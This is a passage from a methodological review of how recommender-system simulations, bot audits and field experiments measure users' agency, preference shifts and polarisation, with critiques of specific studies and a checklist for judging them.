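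With every recommender, people spread their own visits more evenly. The largest change came from MultiVAE, a neural network that learns a compressed description of each person's history. At full adoption, it cut the average person's coefficient from about 0.2 to 0.09, but raised the coefficient for the whole city by about 47%, to 0.7. A nearest-neighbour recommender based on similar venues lowered the city's coefficient by about 7%, to 0.44. The two had predicted real visits about equally well, with hit rates of 19% and 17%, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

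Both changes can happen at once if people add the same new places. Suppose four friends each have two local restaurants of their own, and each goes three times to one and once to the other. An app then sends them all to the same four famous restaurants, once each. Each friend now visits four restaurants instead of two, but the group as a whole visits four instead of eight. In the MultiVAE simulation, the most popular tenth of venues received 57% of people's first visits to new places, compared with 33% of the links between people and venues in the earlier data. (First visits in the simulation without a recommender would have been a better comparison, because trying new places may differ from ordinary going out even when nobody uses an app.)

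Part of the rise in individual variety comes from how the model simulates users. At full adoption, simulated users stop following the rule that usually sends them back to their favourites, so they return only if the recommender suggests it. Real people may consult an app mainly when they want somewhere new. Recommendations would then replace other ways of exploring, visits to old favourites would continue, and individual variety might change much less.

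The reference probably also spreads visits too evenly across venues. When simulated people explore by themselves, they favour areas with many venues but ignore how popular each venue is. Real people hear about popular restaurants from friends, so some of the concentration would occur without a recommender.

Mauro and colleagues did test many variations. Their results for Tokyo were similar, as were the MultiVAE results with daily retraining. But they kept the same rule for independent choices throughout and gave everyone the same adoption rate. They call the study a "what-if analysis" and offer its results as conjectures for others to test on real platforms, which seems right.

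The simulation takes the time and category of every visit from real data, so nobody in it can stay at home, or go to a park instead of a bar. This is the main gap for a study of agency. The simulation can show whether recommendations redistribute people among restaurants, but not whether they make people eat out more than they meant to.

### When all users share a choice rule

Most simulations give every user the same choice rule. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) tested what simulations lose by doing this. They took film ratings by 2,461 people from 2008 to 2010, used the first year for training and simulated the next two in steps of 30 days. At each step, a recommender offered every user ten films, and a choice rule decided which of them the user watched. The researchers ran 14 choice rules with each of five recommenders, then compared the mix of genres in each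 simulated history with the mix in the real person's history.

None of the 14 rules was the best match for more than 25.8% of users under any recommender. This is weaker evidence against a shared rule than it appears, because several of the 14 were versions of the same rule with different settings. The 25.8% comes from the nearest-neighbour recommender, where the five versions of the winning rule were together the best match for 54% of users.

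The comparison also mixes up how people choose with how much they watch. The winning rule gives the first film on the list a 25% chance of being picked, the second 6%, and later films progressively less. If the simulation applies these chances to each film separately, as the formula suggests, the simulated user watches about one recommended film every three months. The real people rated about two films a month. A simulated user who watches almost nothing keeps nearly the same history they started with, and that history already resembles the real person's.

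The results with random recommendations support this explanation. When the list is in random order, the positions a rule favours can't matter, so taking the first two films and taking any two both scored 0.840 for genre match. The rule under which simulated users watch the fewest films scored 0.864, and a rule under which they watch about 3.4 films a month scored 0.829. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of choices affects their measures. A better comparison would have each simulated user watch as many films as the real person did.

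They also built a "mosaic" in which each user follows whichever rule had matched them best with the nearest-neighbour recommender. With the other recommenders, the mosaic improved the average genre match by at most 0.005 over the best shared rule, and with random recommendations it was slightly worse. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers assigned the rules and scored the mosaic on the same two years of behaviour. Assigning the rules on the first year and scoring the mosaic on the second would be a fairer test.

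So the study gives little reason to think that a shared rule distorts the average much. It can still hide opposite effects on different people, as a simulation of social media use shows. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, modelled users as a mixture of habit and planning. The value that a user assigns to an action is

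$$Q = \beta\, Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}$$

where a lower $\beta$ means a more habitual user. They varied $\beta$ and how addictive people found the content, and ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender that maximised engagement, most users who found nearly all the content addictive ended up overusing the platform. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left. An average over both groups could look like moderate use, though hardly anyone used the platform moderately.

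Livella and colleagues then added a second module, which earns a reward when users avoid content and loses one when they stay too long. This reduced overuse, but in one version many users eventually left altogether. The researchers treat this as a sustainability problem, though it may be a good result for users' ability to decline. The measure can't settle whether it is, because the researchers decided in advance which states count as healthy, and the simulated users have no preferences about how much to use the platform.

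### Distance from a safe course

Carroll and colleagues wanted a measure that a platform could calculate without first deciding which changes in people's tastes are good. They suggest listing some "safe shifts", ways preferences could change without much cause for concern, and measuring how far a policy moves people's preferences away from them. A large distance means the policy needs investigation, but some harmless policies will also have one, because nobody can list every harmless way for tastes to change.

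The distance compares two valuations of the items people choose:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{u}_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the item a person chooses at step $t$ under the policy, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is their preferences at that step, and $\mathbf{u}_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences they would have on the safe course. Suppose a feed turns a jazz fan into a football fan. The person now values a football clip at 1 but would have valued it at 0 on the safe course, so each football clip they choose adds 1 to the distance.

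Carroll and colleagues compare people's preferences under a policy with two references. The first is the person's initial preferences, so any change can count against the policy. They call this "very crude" because people's tastes change all the time. The second is natural preference shifts, the changes that would have happened without steering. They estimate these by showing people random slates.

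They applied both to the simulated users from their earlier test, who all started near the same point on the circle. Users on another part of the circle followed their tastes more strictly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. A "myopic" recommender maximised immediate engagement, and a "long-term" one maximised total engagement over the whole run. The penalised versions maximised the sum of the first three rows below. Some of these figures appeared earlier as the true values used to check the learned user model.

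| | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value by the preferences that the policy induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| Distance from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

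The last two rows are the first row minus the second and third rows, respectively. The long-term recommender without a penalty looks best when judged by current tastes, but it is also by far the furthest from both references. The myopic recommender never planned ahead, but it still moved people in the same direction, though less far.

The penalty greatly reduced both distances. Carroll and colleagues say that engagement fell only slightly, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that few platforms would consider small. The penalised policy also scores well on the sum it was trained to maximise, which is unsurprising and shows that the penalty works as designed, but not that the sum measures what matters.

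The penalised long-term policy in the table learned by interacting with the simulated users, which on a real platform would mean experimenting on people. Carroll and colleagues also trained a version using only the user model they had learned from logs. Judged by the users' true preferences, its total for the first three rows was 15.52, close to the 16.05 of the version in the table. So in this setting, a platform could have trained a gentler recommender without trying bad ones on anyone.

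Despite its name, the distance can be negative, as in the last column, where people chose items they would have valued more with their initial tastes than with their current ones. The distance can also miss large changes in taste. If someone's taste moves all the way from jazz to folk while the feed shows only mixtures of the two, they value these mixtures equally under the old taste and the new one, so the distance is zero. A study should therefore also measure directly how far preferences moved, which is easy in a simulation because the program stores them.

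### Is a random feed natural?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define natural shifts as the changes in someone who could see and take in all the content there is and had full agency over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use random slates instead, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what people see.

A random feed also influences people, because it shows them whatever the catalogue contains most of. If the catalogue were full of gambling clips, a growing interest in gambling would look natural. The simulated users respond strongly to this, since they adapt their tastes to what they expect to see. Their preferences drifted with random slates too, in the opposite direction from their drift with the two unpenalised recommenders. Real people without a recommender would search, ask friends or follow particular authors,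 and many would abandon a random feed within minutes, but the simulated users could do none of these things.

The reference can also fail completely with another user model. Under mere exposure, where people come to like what they see, random items leave simulated users nearly indifferent to everything, as explained earlier. Judged by their natural preferences, every item would be worth about zero. The third row of the table would be close to zero for every policy, so it would no longer distinguish a harmful policy from a harmless one, and the distance from natural preferences would equal engagement.

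It makes sense to report a policy's distance from several references, such as random slates, a chronological feed and a feed without profiling. If the policy is far from all of them, the result doesn't depend much on what counts as natural. If it is far from only one, that reference needs as much scrutiny as the policy.

### Changed preferences and lost agency

The distance from initial preferences can mistake a welcome change in taste for a loss of agency. Suppose the man who is trying to give up gambling values clips about football odds at 0.8 and videos about hiking at 0.3, and would like those numbers to be the other way round. Feed A keeps showing him odds, and his tastes stay the same. Feed B shows him hiking, and after some months his tastes have changed as he hoped. The table gives the distance for each item he then chooses:

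| Reference | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes he started with | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| The tastes he said he wanted | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

Measured against his initial tastes, the feed that helped him looks harmful, and the feed that kept him where he didn't want to be gets a perfect score. Measuring against his stated aims reverses the result. Carroll and colleagues' formula allows stated aims as the reference because any course of preferences can serve as the safe one.

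A feed can change people's stated aims as well as their tastes, for instance by persuading the man that gambling is harmless. A study should therefore record aims at the start and again later, and check whether they changed more under the policy than under the reference. If they did, researchers can't use the measure to decide which set of aims to respect. People may also have no aims for most of what they watch, in which case a change in taste is weak evidence of any loss.

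### Variety that comes from steering

Researchers often use diversity as a sign that a feed leaves people free. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender to show how badly this can go wrong. It works like the soft-max recommender, except that it recommends only items that lie in the direction in which the user's preferences seem to be moving:

$$P(\mathbf{v}) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\beta\, \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{u}_t} & \text{if } \mathbf{v} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_t - \mathbf{u}_{t-1}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

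Here $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the recommender's current estimate of the user's preferences and $\mathbf{v}$ is an item. Suppose the estimate has just moved from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.1), a change of (−0.05, 0.1). An item at (0, 1) passes the test because its inner product with this change is 0.1. An item at (1, 0) has the higher predicted rating, but the recommender withholds it because the estimate has moved away from it, giving an inner product of −0.05. Curmei and colleagues call this recommender "persistent".

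In simulations of users with mere exposure, the recommender can keep moving users around the space of items, and they come to like much of what they encounter. Compared with soft-max, it raised both the average rating and the entropy of what users consumed, a measure of diversity that is highest when choices are spread evenly over all items.

Curmei and colleagues prove that when users' tastes never change, soft-max gives the highest entropy for any given average rating, so no policy can beat it on both. In their simulation with fixed tastes, the persistent recommender did worse than soft-max. If a policy beats soft-max on both measures in a simulation, it must therefore be benefiting from changes in the users.

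Entropy doesn't capture this because it doesn't depend on the order in which people see things. Suppose one listener hears an equal mix of four genres every month, while another hears only jazz for three months, then only folk, then only metal, then only rap. Over the year, both have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four genres. In any single month, the first listener's entropy is still 2 bits, but the second's is zero. So researchers should calculate diversity over short periods as well as the whole run, and report it alongside how far preferences moved.

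Reachability is another way to assess the same recommender. At each step, about half the space of items has no chance of appearing. But a user who understood the system could reverse its direction by giving the next item a surprisingly low rating, because the estimate of their taste would then move the other way. Maximum reachability over a few rounds might therefore be high. Expected reachability would be lower, because the simulated users rate honestly and never try this.

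### Measures for each sense of agency

Diversity and distance are indirect measures of agency. A simulation can also measure the three senses of agency more directly, at the start and end of each run, and compare the change with that under the reference policy.

| Sense of agency | Measure | What the user model must include |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what is shown | Expected reachability of the items that people say they want | Which controls people use, and when |
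| A say in how preferences change | Distance from the tastes that people said they wanted | Aims, stored separately from current tastes |
| Ability to decline | Share of sessions that end when planned, and use of a feed without profiling | Plans, and an option to stop at every step |

None of the simulations in this section meets all the requirements in the last column, but some researchers have included parts of them. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Buhayh and others in which users can switch between a general recommender and one for a niche genre. Users with niche tastes and providers of niche items both benefited. Researchers could use a similar option to test whether people still leave a feed that suits them badly after a year of using it.

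The measures can also move in opposite directions. A feed that learns when someone wants to stop, and helps them stop, may improve their ability to decline while making their recommendations harder to change. A single agency score would hide this trade-off, so a study should report the measures separately.

### Chess players against models of themselves

The 2023 report *In the Mirror* proposes running a loop with real chess players. Each would play repeatedly against a "mirror", a personal model of the kind described in the last section. The mirror would also learn from the new games, so it would follow changes in the player's style. The hypothesis is that the players' bad habits would get stronger and their play would become narrower.

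Real players are an advantage here. The personal models predict moves but don't learn from losing, so two of them playing each other couldn't show what repeated games do to a person. Researchers can also use a chess engine to judge each of the players' moves. The proposal would measure players before and after, including in games against other people, and it lists several signs of harm. Each of them could have another cause:

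| Proposed sign of harm | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| More blunders, meaning moves that cut the estimated chance of winning by over 10% | Tiredness, or more difficult positions |
| Moves further from the engine's best choice on average | The player is trying unfamiliar openings |
| Less varied moves | The player has learned which moves are good |
| Fewer different openings | The player is preparing a few openings thoroughly |
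| The model becomes more certain of the player's moves | The model has had more of the player's games to learn from |
| A lower rating | A run of bad luck |

The last cause in the model's row is additional training, which researchers can rule out as a source of increased certainty by testing the player's later moves with the original model.

Narrower play is the hardest sign to interpret, because it is often part of improving. Suppose a beginner chooses evenly among five moves in a position where only one is good. The entropy is 2.32 bits. If, after practice, the player picks the good move 90% of the time and one other move 10% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. On the diversity measure alone, this improvement would count as a loss of agency. The proposal is to look for narrower play together with more blunders and a lower rating, which partly avoids this problem. It would also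 help to measure variety only in positions where the engine rates several moves about equally, since losing variety there doesn't make anyone stronger. Even then, play may narrow because the player has chosen to specialise.

A bigger weakness is that the report describes no control group. People who play a lot of chess change anyway. If blunders fell from 5% to 4.5% of moves among players who faced their own mirrors, but from 5% to 4% among similar players who faced another opponent, the mirrors would have slowed the first group's learning even though they improved. The best control would probably be another player's mirror at the same rating, with players assigned at random to their own mirror or someone else's. Both groups would then face an opponent that makes human mistakes, and differ only in whether the mistakes are their own.

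It isn't obvious which group would do better. As the proposal assumes, an opponent who shares a player's blind spots won't exploit them. But the player may notice a weakness more easily after seeing the opponent show it every evening, and self-play worked well for AlphaZero.

The report sets out a plan and has no results. Building the software was beyond the scope of a two-week project, and an attempt to add support for Chess.com games, which would have made recruitment easier, was unfinished. The event's participants hoped to carry out the plan in the following months.

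The report also acknowledges that chess is a limited substitute for a feed. Chess players know what they are trying to achieve and choose to play against the model, whereas people on a feed may not know what the recommender is maximising. A mirror also doesn't select what the player sees from a larger collection. A closer experiment might use a program that picks practice puzzles. One group would get puzzles like those they had chosen or enjoyed before, and another would get random puzzles of the same difficulty. The program would be a recommender, and researchers could still use the engine to check whether players who had narrowed their practice had also become worse at everything else.

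## Testing a user model against real people

A closed-loop simulation shows what follows from its user model, but not whether real people respond as the model does. Researchers have to test that by comparing the model with real people, and some tests are much harder to pass than others.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it asks | How a wrong model can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Overall statistics | Do simulated users watch as much as real ones, and as varied a mix? | Mistakes about individuals cancel out. A weakened chess engine can lose as often as a beginner while playing different moves. |
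| Held-out actions | Can the model predict choices it wasn't trained on? | The choices come from the same feed, and models that disagree about other feeds may agree about this one. |
| Behaviour under a changed policy | Can it predict what people do with a different feed? | People click on different things when the offer changes, even if nothing in them has changed. |
| Lasting change in the person | Can it predict how people will differ months later, when they all see the same things? | It may be right about these people and these months but wrong about longer periods. |

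A study needs only the test that its claim depends on. Predicting held-out actions is enough to support a forecast of next week's clicks on the current feed. A claim about agency usually needs one of the last two tests, because it concerns a feed that people haven't had yet or a change in people that outlasts the feed. Researchers have tested the Netflix model under a changed policy, but not against lasting change in viewers.

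In the two strongest tests, researchers should record the forecast before they see the results, because a model with several adjustable rates can usually fit a finished experiment whatever the outcome.

### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose a model predicts each choice correctly 95% of the time, far better than the 57% that Maia-3 manages with chess moves. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 50 choices in a row right is

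$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If the model is instead always right about 95% of people and always wrong about the rest, it gets all 50 choices right for that 95%. Its accuracy per step is 95% in both cases, so researchers can't infer from that figure how well a model reproduces whole histories.

A claim about averages may still hold when most predicted histories contain errors. Suppose half of people's real choices are sport, and the model predicts 95% of choices correctly, mistaking sport for other things as often as the reverse. It then predicts a sport share of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%, which is exactly right, although only 8% of its predicted histories are entirely correct. But if all of its errors turn other choices into sport, it predicts 55%.

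In a closed loop, an error at one step also changes the next slate and so the next choice. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.1 percentage points to someone's predicted interest in sport:

| What each step does to the error so far | Total error after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10%, because tastes return towards a baseline | 1 point |
| Leaves it unchanged | 5 points |
| Increases it by 5%, because the feed and the taste reinforce each other | 21 points |

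Radicalisation is one of the hardest things to forecast with a simulation, because the feedback loop that strengthens a person's tastes also magnifies the user model's mistakes.

### The same comics in two orders

People whose tastes never change should give the same items the same ratings in any order. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five comic series: conservative political cartoons, liberal political cartoons, a family strip, an office strip and a gag strip. Online workers read ten comics from each series and rated each comic from 1 to 9, within 30 minutes. Forty workers got the five series in rotation. Another 38 got the same 50 comics one series at a time.

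The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks. Leqi and colleagues also split the participants by whether they read comics daily.

| Series | Everyone | Daily readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

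The largest overall difference, 0.57, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.84. After correcting for running five tests, Leqi and colleagues found significant differences at the 10% level for the two political series and the family strip. At the more usual 5% level, only the political series would be significant.

The interval is probably too narrow. To calculate it, they resampled individual ratings, which treats one person's ten ratings of a series as ten independent opinions. But some people rate everything generously. The 95% range for a reader's total score in the rotation group was 216 to 417 over 50 comics, so readers' average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. Two groups of about 40 such people would typically differ by around 0.23 points by chance, and a fairer interval for the largest difference would be roughly 0.1 to 1.0. (The paper also describes a test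 that reshuffles whole participants, which should avoid this problem. Its p-values match the narrow intervals so closely, though, that the test may have treated ratings as independent too.)

The difference between daily and other readers needs similar caution, because each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people. Chance could explain why daily readers preferred blocks. It is less likely to explain the other readers' ratings, which were 0.94 points higher in rotation on average across the five series. So the experiment is still evidence against fixed tastes, but that evidence comes mostly from people who don't read comics every day.

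The experiment doesn't establish how tastes change. Under the mere-exposure equation with a rate of 0.1, someone who starts out indifferent to five unrelated series would give them an average rating of 0.35 in blocks and 0.12 in rotation, on a scale where 1 is the most they could come to like them. Overall, participants tended to give higher ratings in rotation, which fits boredom better. It also fits tiredness, because everyone in the block group read the last series after 40 other comics. Or a political cartoon may seem funnier after a family strip, which would change the ratings without any change in taste. Giving both groups the same ten new comics a week later would help to separate these explanations and test for lasting change.

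### Bots as user models

Some of the evidence that YouTube steers people towards extreme videos comes from audits that use bots as user models. The bots click on recommendations by a fixed rule, so they model a person with no preferences.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) showed how much this can matter. They simulated 600 users, from far left to far right, and 600 videos on five political topics. The two extreme topics had the fewest videos and appealed to the fewest users. At each step, the recommender offered 20 videos that similar users had watched.

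When users picked videos at random, the recommender showed them a growing amount of extreme content. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps (far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue). When users picked videos in proportion to how much they valued them, they watched no more extreme content than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue. An auditor using bots that pick at random would therefore conclude that the recommender amplifies extremism, while someone studying what people watch would conclude that it doesn't.

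Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model something like an "existence proof". They ran it with one set of parameters and don't claim it is realistic. A more important limitation for studying agency is that users' tastes are fixed. Nobody in the simulation can come to want more extreme videos, so it can help explain who watches extreme content but not whether watching it changes people.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real viewing histories instead of invented tastes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. From a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 viewers, including 93 from a group that watched a lot of far-right content, though that group accounted for only about 1% of the histories. For each viewer, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot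 then watched the next 60 videos the person had really chosen. The others took the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations generally ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by 0.002 to 0.003. The difference is therefore 0.04 to 0.06 larger for someone with 20 more such videos than another viewer, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08.

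This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 led viewers to more extreme videos than they would have chosen anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues go further and call the difference between the two kinds of path the user's "preference". But the real viewers had already been using YouTube and its recommendations when they made their choices. If years of recommendations had created someone's taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own. The bots can't show this effect because none of them has tastes that could change.

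Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring control over the feed. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a moderate one. With either length of history, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still recommended a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A person who changed their mind could therefore change most of what YouTube showed them by choosing about 30 moderate videos in a row. A user model is needed to estimate how many people would do that.

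### Changing what real people see

Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. In one condition, two suggestions came from each side of the issue. In the other, three of the four came from the same side as the video they had just watched. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

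The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, but almost all the effects on their policy views were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were two small conservative shifts in one experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and some sequences became steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues again report no substantial effect on attitudes.

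These results are weaker evidence about preference dynamics than they seem, because the slanted suggestions changed people's choices very little. They raised the share of chosen videos that came from people's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which over four choices is between a quarter and half of one video. To produce an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, replacing one opposing video with a friendly one would have to shift someone's views by roughly 0.04 to 0.17. A user model in which each replacement shifts views by 0.01 predicts an effect of at most 0.005 here, far too small to detect. Yet if such shifts simply added up, 20 replacements would move someone across a fifth of the scale.

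Single videos did seem to persuade people. Among moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video had effects two or three times as large as the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect from slanted suggestions.

In every condition of the experiments, people chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random. They often could not tell a video's leaning from its thumbnail. A choice rule that makes simulated partisans nearly always pick videos from their own side would therefore describe these participants poorly.

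Other experiments changed people's real feeds. In 2020, researchers working with Meta reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, limited reshared posts and restored chronological feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread, notes that, contrary to predictions, seeing less from like-minded sources did not reduce polarised attitudes.

More recently, Piccardi and others used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. For ten days they moved posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down. Participants who saw less hostility rated their warmth towards the opposing party about two points higher on a 100-point scale. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this fits the earlier results, because changing a feed's slant does little while changing its hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also noted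 that the experiment ran at the height of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for much longer, on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives gave more prominence to posts that bridge political divides, and another added news from reliable sources. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. People used X slightly more and Facebook and Reddit slightly less. Adding news reduced polarisation even when that feed was analysed separately, which doesn't fit the idea that only changes in hostility matter.

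A user model of political feeds should be able to reproduce these results:

| Experiment | Length | Result to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes | Viewing changes, but views on policy barely do |
| Piccardi and others, on X | Ten days | Warmth towards the opposing party rises by about 2 degrees |
| Gauthier and others, on X | Seven weeks | Turning the algorithm on moves policy views by 0.12 standard deviations but not hostility, and turning it off does neither |
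| Stray and colleagues | Up to six months | The gap in warmth narrows by about 1.5 degrees |

Many models of radicalisation describe a person's politics with one number, from left to right. They can't reproduce this table, because policy views and feelings about the other party moved separately. A model also needs a number for each user's hostility to the other party, and something that persists after the algorithm is turned off, such as the list of accounts the user follows.

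The results in the table also fit poorly with a model in which every exposure adds the same amount. Such a model would predict a much larger effect after several months than after ten days, but the two effects were about the same size. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments changed different posts and studied different people, and one measured warmth towards the opposing party while the other measured the gap between the parties. Measuring the same people under the same feed after ten days, one month and six months would test the model properly.

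Testing a model's assumptions and predictions separately is better than comparing the finished model with whatever experiments exist. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) does this for a model of ranking. One controlled experiment tests the model's assumptions about how people behave, and another supports its prediction that personalised rankings which reward engagement increase polarisation. If a model passed the first kind of test but failed the second, its creators would know they had left something out.

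### Why models predict more extremism than researchers find

In a simple model of a filter bubble, people watch what they like, the recommender shows them more of it, and they come to like it more. If the model runs for long enough, everyone in it becomes an extremist. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) asks why this hasn't happened to most people, although the technology has existed for years. He gives three reasons why a feedback loop can exist without running out of control.

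Some feedback loops correct themselves. When a feed shows someone too much sport, they get bored and click on something else, and the recommender then shows less of it. Effects also level off. The first few videos on an unfamiliar subject may have a large influence and the hundredth very little. In one of Trilling's illustrations, a straight line reaches 1.35 by the tenth step on a scale that ends at 1, while a curve rises quickly and then flattens below the maximum. People also have friends, jobs and other sources of news, which a model with only a user and an algorithm leaves out.

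All of this is plausible, but it makes the theory very flexible. A researcher who finds no effect could always say that one of the three reasons must have applied. To avoid this, user models should include the mechanisms explicitly, so that researchers can check what each one predicts:

- If boredom regulates the loop, people's click rate on a topic should fall as its share of the feed rises, and recover after a break.
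- If effects level off, people who are new to a topic should change more than people who have watched it for years.
- If outside influences limit the loop, people who get most of their news from one feed should change more than people with many sources.

Trilling cites a news app whose users stopped clicking on recommendations after getting too many similar ones, which supports the first of these.

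Feeds could also radicalise only a few users. Suppose a feed moves 1% of its users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the others. The average moves by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, unless it used data from before the experiment to reduce the noise. So the small average effects in these experiments are strong evidence against models in which most users radicalise, but much weaker evidence against models in which a few do. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable users.

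### What stays hard to test

Agency isn't directly observable, and even a model that predicts every click can be wrong about whether people got what they wanted. In the comics experiment, some participants chose the next series themselves, and others read what an algorithm picked for them. The algorithm with the second-highest average score slightly beat self-selection, with 324 points against 319 over 50 comics. But 81% of the 74 people who chose for themselves felt that the comics matched their preferences, compared with 75% of the 40 who had that algorithm. This difference could easily be chance, and Leqi and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Still, researchers could not have detected such a difference from ratings alone.

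Slow effects are hard to measure because people drop out of long studies. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 answers to their opening survey and 3,739 to the last one a few months later. They found no sign that dropping out depended on which feed people had, which makes bias in the comparison between groups less likely. But dropout is a particular problem for a study of the ability to decline, because people who leave the platform may be exercising that ability.

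Randomising individuals can also miss effects that spread between them. As Pappalardo and colleagues explain, people in the control group still see what people in the treatment group post and choose, so the experiment may underestimate or overestimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Creators also don't adjust to a feed that only a few thousand people have. A user model could estimate these wider effects, but an experiment that randomises individuals can't test those estimates. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same feed would help test them.

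Platforms hold most of the data. Browser extensions let researchers collect it independently on desktop computers but not in mobile apps, where people do much of their scrolling. Europeans can request the records a company holds about them and donate these to researchers. Trilling notes that such records often cover months or years. That makes them well suited to studying change over time, but people who donate their data may differ from those who don't.

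Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by allowing vetted researchers to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers who want to test a user model should ask for the results of experiments the platform has already run, as well as detailed logs. They can use this data to test predictions of held-out actions. The stronger tests require an existing experiment or a platform that agrees to run one, because Article 40 doesn't oblige platforms to assign anyone to a new feed.

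The last difficulty is ethical, because the most direct test of a model that predicts radicalisation would be to try to radicalise people. Liu and colleagues chose gun control and the minimum wage partly because experiments on subjects such as white nationalism or vaccine scepticism would have raised serious ethical problems. The subjects that people worry about most therefore have the least experimental evidence.

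Researchers can often test a model in the safe direction instead. If a model predicts that a year of betting clips strengthens the urge to gamble, it should also predict how quickly the urge fades when the clips stop. Researchers could check this with volunteers who want to cut down. A correct prediction would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may be right about one direction and wrong about the other. In the experiment on X, for example, turning the algorithm on had an effect that turning it off didn't reverse.

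### A checklist for judging a study

Winecoff and others argued in 2021 that simulations of recommenders resemble experiments and should meet the same standards. Most of these questions apply to both simulations and experiments.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about an average, a minority or individuals? | The study tests averages and draws conclusions about vulnerable users. |
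| Which of the four tests has the user model passed? | It predicts old clicks well, and the study uses it to forecast changes in taste. |
| When did the researchers make their forecast? | They adjusted the model after seeing the results. |
| Would another user model fit the same data and reverse the conclusion? | The study repeats one model many times and reports a narrow range. |
| What can the simulated users do? | They can't leave, get bored or find things elsewhere. |
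| How long is the simulation compared with the data behind it? | Five weeks of data support a forecast for three years. |
| How much did the experiment change what people saw and chose? | A study finds no effect but changed less than one video per person. |
| Does the analysis treat each person, or each simulated run, as one observation? | Thousands of ratings from 80 people produce a very narrow interval. |
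| Who is missing? | People who quit, mobile users or the heaviest users are absent. |
| How does the study measure agency, and did anyone ask the users what they wanted? | Engagement, diversity or distance from old tastes is the only measure. |
| Could someone else repeat it? | The code, parameters or starting histories are unavailable. |
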